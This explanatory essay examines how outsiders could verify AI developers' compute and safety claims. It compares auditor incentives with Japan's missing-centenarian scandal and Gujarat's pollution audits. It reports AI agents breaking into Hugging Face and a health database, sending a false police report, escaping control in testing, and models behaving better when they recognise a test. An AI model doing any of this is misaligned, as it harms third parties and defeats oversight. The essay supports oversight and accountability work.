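Researchers have been designing ways to verify a training run without trusting the developer's records. Much of this work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model). Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, in a form that an inspector could check later without reading the weights. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it had arrived at those weights. Governments would also track who bought the chips, so that nobody could build up a large unregistered supply.

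The snapshots would not need to be frequent. Suppose a secret run takes up 10% of a data centre's chip time, and an inspector examines snapshots from randomly chosen chips and moments. Each snapshot has a 10% chance of coming from the secret run, so 44 of them give a 99% chance of catching it. If the run takes up 1%, the inspector needs about 460. Once caught, the developer would be holding weights that it could not trace to any run it had declared. In the example above based on Anthropic's spending, a run of 10²⁶ was 1.4% of a quarter's chip-hours, and random snapshots would seem to take much less work than accounting for the other 98.6%.

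Later in 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud worked on the second part of this plan in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A developer gives the inspector its training data, its code and a series of checkpoints. The inspector picks a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the developer's. The weights cannot match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently each time, and a dishonest developer can try to disguise cheating as rounding differences.

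Choi and colleagues therefore added a test based on memorization. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so a checkpoint should do slightly better on the data the developer claims to have used immediately before it. They also had the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that set the order of the data. In experiments on small language models, the tests detected a wide range of attempts to fake a training record. A false total would be hard to reconcile with a full training record, because omitting a quarter of the training would leave a jump between two checkpoints that training on the declared data could not produce.

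More recent work combines several methods, in case one fails. A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent approaches that countries could use to check each other's large AI projects. One used security features built into the chips, two used separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three relied on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Much of the hardware did not exist yet or had not been tested against a serious attempt to cheat.

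| Check | What it can reveal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates from public information | Roughly how large a run was, with errors of several times | In use, mainly by Epoch AI |
| Developer's documentation | The method and assumptions behind a figure | The EU can demand it |
| Evaluators inside the company | Whether logs, job records and totals agree | In place at Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly for other purposes |
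| Bills, chip sales and power readings | A ceiling on total compute | The records exist, but no regulator is known to match them routinely with reported figures |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the declared data produced the weights | Tested on small models |
| Snapshots by the chips and a register of chip owners | Undeclared runs | Design only |

The check by evaluators inside the company is the closest to regular use. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing how it divides its compute among purposes, as one of three measures of the pace of AI development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor these measures, with access to data comparable to what the company's own risk assessors have. The division of total compute doesn't give a figure for any single model, but an evaluator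 who can verify it would have most of the records needed to verify such a figure.

The public might still not see the result. Anthropic has redacted evidence from a METR study because the evidence could help competitors, and competitors would obviously like to know parameter and token counts. METR had kept the right there to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. An auditor of training compute would need at least the same right, and preferably also the right to publish whether each model is above or below the threshold.

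All of these checks become harder if capable models need less compute, which is why backslashN called Anthropic's statement bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations but 29 days for one of 10²⁵. The smaller run is easier to hide among other work, and many more organisations could afford it. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities require. Nesov roughly guessed that a developer using the best methods of 2026 would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match the first Fable 5 model.

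## How do the incentives of families and town halls differ from those of AI developers?

Most Japanese families gained nothing from a wrong register entry, and town halls gained little beyond avoiding some trouble. An AI developer can gain a great deal by making a model look safer than it is, including customers, investment and an earlier release. Several pressures push developers to be accurate, but they work much better on claims about a model's capabilities than on claims about its dangers.

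### Families

Nearly three-quarters of the 584 people whom Japanese municipalities could not find were not pensioners, so their families received no pension from the error. Local officials complained that many families moved elderly relatives into nursing homes without doing the paperwork, according to the Associated Press's *Mystery as Tokyo loses track of its centenarians* (2010). The relative was then alive but registered at the wrong address, and the family had little reason to correct the record.

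A family drawing a dead relative's pension had a motive to hide the death, and that motive grew stronger with time. If Sogen Kato's relatives had reported his death in the week it happened, they would have had to fill in some forms and arrange a funeral, but after thirty years they would have had to explain to the police a mummified body and several million yen in pension payments.

The money came from a large fund, so no individual lost enough to notice, and the person whose name the family was using could not complain. Neighbours might realise they had not seen the old man for years, but they usually had no duty to tell anyone.

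### Town halls

Town halls did not profit from unreported deaths, but looking for missing centenarians was unpleasant work. According to PRI (2013), the head of Adachi ward's services for the elderly said of Kato, "I honestly believed the man wanted to live in isolation". Accepting the family's story let the ward avoid an argument with them. The Christian Science Monitor reported that strict privacy laws introduced in 2005 had also made it harder to track people down.

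If a clerk struck a living person off the register by accident, that person could lose services and would soon complain, but leaving a dead person on it brought no such complaint. A cautious clerk would therefore leave doubtful entries alone, even with no interest in protecting a fraud.

A town hall that looked for missing centenarians risked embarrassment. Kobe looked, and announced more of them than the rest of the country combined. Anthropic has a similar problem, because some of its known errors came to light only when it rechecked its own figures.

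### AI developers

An AI developer has the roles of both the family and the town hall. It knows what happened, writes the record and stores the evidence. It also chooses the test, a power that had no equivalent in the Japanese case because families could not decide what counted as being alive.

A reputation for safety is worth money. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an article on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. A good test result also lets a developer release a model on time.

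Some legal penalties, such as California's maximum fine of $1 million for a false statement, can be small compared with the revenue from releasing a model sooner. Suppose a new model would add a tenth to the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, about the minimum for a large developer under the law. Each week of delay would cost the company about $960,000 in sales, so skipping a week of awkward tests would almost cover the fine. A company a hundred times bigger would cover it by releasing the model less than two hours sooner. If a company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected cost of the maximum fine would be only $100,000.

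The company would pay that fine, whereas in the Kato case police arrested the people who had kept quiet about his death. An engineer who runs a weak test is unlikely to face anything comparable, and may own shares that rise if the release goes well.

Correcting an old figure gets easier for a developer over time, because companies replace their models every few months and a flattering score soon stops bringing in customers. Anthropic corrected its February risk rating in August, when it had newer models to sell. A household, by contrast, had only one pension to lose, and the money kept coming until somebody confessed or got caught.

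The people harmed are also different. Some victims of an unsafe model know about it, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke in. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits brought against five AI developers in November, alleges several other cases, including AI agents getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. These victims can complain, but an understated score on a biological weapons test has no victim until someone uses the model to build a weapon, and by then correcting the score would not help much.

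### Rivals and customers

Competition is a good check on claims that customers care about. Customers who pay for a model that is supposed to be excellent at mathematics will find out fairly quickly if it isn't, but those with no interest in nerve gas will never learn whether its score on a nerve gas test was right. This is probably one reason outsiders caught the problems with the o3 and Llama 4 scores within weeks of release, while many corrections to safety figures came from the developers themselves.

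Rival developers have the skill and the motive to check each other's safety claims, but they also have similar problems of their own. When California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' break-ins, a company spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major lab had identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). If that is true, a developer that exposed a competitor's failures would invite others to look for the same failures in its own models.

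### Staff

Dozens of people may know how a developer got a safety figure, whereas only a few relatives had to keep the secret in Kato's house. Suppose each person who knows about a false figure has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 4% if two people know and 64% if 50 do.

These numbers are invented. Employees also do not decide independently, because they all see what happens to the first person who speaks up. If seeing this cut each employee's chance of reporting to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report among the 50 would fall to 22%.

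On 1 October 2026, news came out that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). All three denied dealing with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs.

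One of those fired, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by campaigners for AI whistleblowers. Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing the company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

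Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the three researchers. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and an employee who leaks them is not necessarily a whistleblower. But other employees have probably concluded that talking to an evaluator is risky unless the company has clearly approved it. An auditor who relies on staff to point out missing records would therefore learn less.

Money can also keep people quiet. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They add that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried AI researchers were legal.

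California's SB 53 goes further, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of staff it protects. An employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator instead of the state may also have less protection.

### Lawsuits and regulators

California's case against OpenAI is the most important test so far of whether a developer can be liable for what it tells the public about safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring people that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. Florida had sued in June, alleging that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings about ChatGPT, according to the Florida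 Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

California is suing mainly under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Its central complaint is about broad assurances and does not depend on showing that OpenAI published a false test score. Liability only for false figures could encourage companies to be vague, because a published deception rate of 2.1% is easier to disprove than a statement like "we take safety seriously". If California wins, vague promises will become riskier too.

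The threat of a lawsuit did not reveal the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disclosed it only after Hugging Face had announced it, according to Koch, and the state's investigation and lawsuit came later.

A regulator that repeatedly questions a company can learn more. The California attorney general's office was already investigating OpenAI and monitoring the rest of the industry when it served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In September, OpenAI had announced six incidents beyond those already known. It eventually told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two numbers may use different definitions, and many of the 80 incidents may have been minor, but the public would probably not have learned the larger number without the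 investigation.

The state says that OpenAI's response to its subpoenas was mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively. A household in Japan could refuse to let an official in, but it usually could not afford lawyers to dispute what he was entitled to see.

### Reasons to overstate the danger

Japanese officials knew that fraud would involve reporting dead people as alive, because no household gained a pension by reporting a living person dead. AI developers can have reasons to either overstate or understate a model's danger. A model that can break into well-defended networks sounds alarming to a regulator but valuable to a company that wants to find the holes in its own network before attackers do. Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling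 point". A claim of danger also brings publicity and gives a developer a reason to keep details secret.

Anthropic told investors in October that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section of its filing ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

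The length of the risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence that they are advertising. The quantum computing company Quantinuum came second with 50,400 words, and nobody expects its machines to end humanity. A company selling shares has to disclose what might hurt investors, and its lawyers have good reason to list too much. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else.

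Developers also have reasons not to sound dangerous. Anthropic warned investors that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company had played down the danger quite a lot to sound like a normal business. So careful readers of the filing disagree about whether it overstates or understates the danger.

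A danger score that outside testers later found to be too high would be stronger evidence of exaggeration. None of the seven known errors described earlier was of this kind, though hardly anyone has looked for one. Auditors should watch for such errors, particularly when a company announces a model it considers too dangerous to release.

An auditor can compare what a developer tells different audiences. A developer writes a system card for customers and the public, and a prospectus for investors, who may sue if the developer hides a risk. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their behaviour. An auditor can check whether the company expresses as much doubt in its system cards. This is a weak cross-check, because the same company wrote both documents.

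### Are a few large companies easier to audit?

Japan had tens of millions of pensioners, while the nonprofits' lawsuit names only five AI developers. A government could send a separate team of auditors to each developer. The health ministry requested 2.6 billion yen for visits and corrections in 2011, about $30 million at the exchange rates of the time. If a full audit of one developer cost $5 million a year, auditing all five would cost $25 million.

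One discovery can also have a much larger effect at a developer. After Kato's body was found, officials still didn't know whether other registered centenarians were alive. But if an auditor finds that a developer's testing software has been miscounting dangerous answers, every score from that software needs correcting.

Households had almost no way to prepare for a check. A family could refuse a visit or invent a trip to a nursing home, but it could not produce a living 111-year-old once an official insisted on seeing him. A developer knows who its auditors are and roughly what they will test, and it can train the model on similar questions beforehand. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and what the public can read. They want auditors to choose their own criteria and prevent developers from gaming them.

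Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem" on the *Scaling Laws* podcast. For years, Volkswagen fooled regulators with software that recognised an official emissions test and made its diesel cars run cleaner until the test was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, which they could do because anyone could get hold of a car. Outsiders can test a released AI model in the same way, but not one that a company uses only internally.

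Preparing for an audit can be honest, as when Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting records for METR. Dishonest preparation is harder to keep quiet in a company than in a family, because somebody has to write the special software or remove the inconvenient logs.

The claim that large companies are easier to audit is probably right about the cost but overstates how reliable the results will be. Auditing a developer may take months, and auditors have to ask what the company would have shown them if it had not known they were coming.

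| Who leaves the record wrong | What they gain | What a correction costs them | Who is harmed | Who might notice | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family with no pension at stake | One form less to fill in | A little paperwork | Hardly anyone | Almost nobody | A penalty, if they knew of the death |
| Family drawing a dead relative's pension | The pension | The pension and a confession | Everyone who pays into the fund | Neighbours, other relatives, a persistent official | Arrest and repayment |
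| Town hall | Less work and no quarrel with the family | Staff time and embarrassment | The pension fund; missing people who need help | Other public offices, journalists | Bad publicity |
| AI developer that understates danger | Customers, investment, an earlier release, lighter regulation | Delay, lost sales, possible lawsuits | Users and strangers | Staff, evaluators, victims of an incident | Fines, lawsuits and lost trust |
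| AI developer that overstates danger | Publicity and a reputation for powerful models | Embarrassment | The public and smaller rivals, if the exaggeration leads to bad rules | Outside testers, if they get access | Political backlash; in theory, fines for false statements |

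## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Japan's experience can't settle this question, because public bodies did the checking there. Municipalities searched for people on their own resident registers, and the Japan Pension Service checked its own pension roll. The nearest thing to an outside audit was in 2018, when the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications audited the pension service, which a different ministry supervises. Families neither chose nor paid the officials who visited them. The pension service also had a reason to check carefully, since it saved money whenever it found that a pensioner had died.

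An AI developer usually chooses its own auditors and sometimes pays them. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India, where auditors lied much less often once the factories stopped choosing and paying them.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a highly industrial state in India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution, and report to both the plant and the state regulator.

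The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no team could audit more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements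 they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of what the auditor reported. Technicians from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.

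In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

They averaged the gaps for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the technicians' exactly would score zero. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

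Near the end of the experiment, technicians also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. In 29% of cases, the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, which was enough to pass and presumably looked less suspicious than a very low one.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing each firm's reports under the two systems showed that firms told the truth more often when the plant was not their customer, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

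Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants improved the most, probably because the regulator acted on the honest reports and saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with some repeat measurements. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take both the central fee and a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still be tempted to skip it.

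The new system also left some problems unsolved. About 30% of its plants filed no audit report in either year, about the same as under the old system. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly that day and switch them off afterwards. AI auditors face a similar problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in normal use.

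### Why an AI version would be harder

Under the Illinois audit law, the company being audited hires the auditor, as in the old Gujarat system. California's register of AI auditors, due by 2029, is similar to certification in Gujarat, which every auditor in the study already had. Certification can keep out people who don't know how to do the work, but it did not stop auditors in Gujarat from filing false reports.

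Financial regulators have also mostly kept the system in which companies pay their own auditors. In 2002 the United States set up a nonprofit body that decides who can audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but this did not become law. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

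They also cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because one audit firm could replace another. In the first year 42 firms took part in the market, and more volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. Only a handful of organisations can investigate an advanced AI model from inside the company, and they have different specialities, so random assignment could waste biologists' time on a system for monitoring AI agents. A public body, rather than the developer, could still choose a suitable evaluator for each job.

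Repeat measurements are the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy in AI auditing. In Gujarat, a technician could go to the same pipe, measure the same chemical by the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. An AI auditor has no such limit, and two honest testers can get very different answers. A bonus for matching another team's number might reward auditors for copying that team's methods.

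A version of the Gujarat scheme looks practical for narrower questions. A second team could rerun a fixed set of prompts on the same model, or recalculate its training compute from the logs. Compute also has legal thresholds, so investigators could look for reported figures that cluster just below them. But they would have a few dozen models to study instead of hundreds of plants with several readings each, so they might not be able to tell a suspicious cluster from a coincidence.

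### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic chose METR to receive the employee-like access it announced in October. METR relies mainly on donations, which fits Anthropic's stated rule that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September essay that embedded evaluators should check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require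 redactions of certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public from METR's November study, and redactions removed most of the study's best evidence. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting only Anthropic's but not the same as seeing the evidence.

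Gyges thinks METR is a poor choice for this role. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

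The objection about power is the most serious. In Gujarat, a plant under the new system could not get rid of its auditor, but Anthropic gave METR its access voluntarily and can presumably end it. The social ties are also a problem, but they have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings. METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the early warning threshold.

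In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, METR agreed with the company's overall ratings of catastrophic risk. Nobody yet knows how Anthropic would respond if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

Anthropic's deal with Accenture, a large consulting firm, looks much more like the old Gujarat system. Accenture will try to make Anthropic's newest models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

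As a customer, Accenture has good reason to want to know about any faults in Claude. It has less reason to publicise them, because a damaging report could upset a business partner and embarrass Accenture in front of clients for whom it uses Claude. Anthropic seems aware of the problem. When it announced the deal, it said that pooled or government funding should pay for such work, but that neither existed yet.

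### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI selected all four of its assessors and set much of their agenda. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company had named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. The agreements OpenAI announced in November differ in scope.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limitation |
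|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | In the first stage, selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, training and test records, monitoring records | The first phase covers a single training run |
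| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, their private reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce has explained its terms in unusual detail. It accepts no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a place to work. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's answers.

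If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. It belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, although Transluce describes it as independent. A court or regulator would be a more convincing final judge.

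The ban on publishing results about internal models is the worst of these terms. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, so the public will miss some findings it could not get any other way.

Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator still depends on the developer for access. In Gujarat, a plant could reward a friendly auditor with another contract, and an AI developer can similarly reward a friendly evaluator with more access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. An evaluator in that position might worry that publishing harsh findings would limit what it gets to see later. There is no evidence that this has influenced Transluce, and its plan to publish refused requests gives it some protection.

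Apollo's terms limit what OpenAI can remove from Apollo's reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo plans two reports and can explain how any redactions weaken them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee has said, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

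Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, and no document mentions it. Under this last rule, Apollo can't publish the allegation unless OpenAI confirms it, although readers would learn that the company had declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company considerable control over evidence that was never written down.

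Goodfire's project sounds less like an audit. Its main purpose is to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company shouldn't choose an auditor it might buy.

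Transluce says its access was not comparable to the "employee-like" access that OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz was still glad that OpenAI brought in four credible organisations without being forced to.

The terms have also improved quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included extracts from its contracts at the time. Assessors needed written approval before publishing anything, and both the contract terms and whatever they learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential. OpenAI offered all of its assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, which some declined. It said that payment never depended on the results.

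In June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications staff still had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

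The November agreements give assessors more freedom, but OpenAI's protocol has a "responsible disclosure" period before publication. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense when it finds that a published score was wrong, because customers might have moved on to the next model before the report came out.

NPR reports that OpenAI believes embedded evaluations have no standards yet. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions. If every evaluator did the same, readers could at least see which ones had accepted tighter restrictions.

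### Government testers

Taxpayers pay for government testing agencies, and AI developers don't choose the agencies' staff. In the autumn of 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes each ran their own tests on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Between them, the tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Using two teams is a little like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because each team may notice something the other missed. The institutes' technical report was dated four weeks after the release, so customers couldn't have used it to decide whether to trust the new version on its first day.

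The British institute has since moved on to testing whether models follow their intended goals. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, in a simulated AI company as research assistants and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. A government institute can choose a subject because it thinks the subject is important, whereas a contracted evaluator has to agree the subject with the developer.

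British and American government testers still largely depend on developers to volunteer their models. A company that dislikes a report can cooperate less next time, so these testers have the same access problem as Transluce despite their public funding. The EU's AI Office is most like the Gujarat regulator, because it can test a model without the company's consent.

Public bodies have weaknesses too. A government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, may be a large customer of theirs, or may keep the results secret. Officials may also fail to press hard enough, as Arakawa ward's did with the relatives of the missing 110-year-old woman, even though the family had neither chosen nor paid them.

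### Paying auditors from a common fund

One proposal is to make developers pay into a common fund and let a public body choose the auditors. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the central fund, so plants in the new system were audited for free. An AI scheme would presumably charge the companies, perhaps in proportion to their revenue. To keep the audits honest, neither the amount a developer pays nor the choice of auditor should depend on what the auditor writes.

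Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year and repeating a fifth of the work adds $1 million, the total of $6 million is about 0.06% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the three months to September 2026. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, the same total would be 1.2% of revenue, which is harder to justify. A fee based on revenue would help smaller developers, as would a simpler audit for companies with less capable models.

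The shortage of qualified people is a bigger problem, and money can't solve it quickly. Someone who can examine a new model's internal workings can probably also get a well-paid job building one. A large fund would let evaluators offer better salaries and train more people, but in the first few years they might mostly hire each other's staff.

Developers could reasonably object that a public body might send in people they don't trust with their secrets. An auditor who moves between companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. But METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently consider this risk acceptable for at least one organisation. A fair compromise would let developers reject individual auditors for specific security reasons or conflicts of interest, as OpenAI can with Transluce, but allow the public body to overrule them.

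Somebody also needs to decide which evidence stays secret. At present developers have most of that power, and their reasons for using it can be good or bad. The public body could read the full report and reject redactions that protected only the company's reputation. The public still would not see everything, but readers would know that somebody outside the company had checked what was missing.

Changing who pays would do less to prevent capture, the tendency of a watchdog to become too sympathetic to the companies it watches. METR's staff would have the same friends in the industry if a government fund paid their salaries, and the officials choosing the auditors might have friends there too. Rules about owning shares in AI companies and taking jobs with them later would help with the most obvious conflicts of interest. OpenAI says its agreements already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off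 periods.

Repeat checks by a separate team would help with the rest, at least for results that a second team can reproduce. Repeat checks worked in Gujarat even though many of the auditors were the same ones who had been filing false reports, so the auditors don't have to be perfectly independent. The second team should probably work in a different building from the first.
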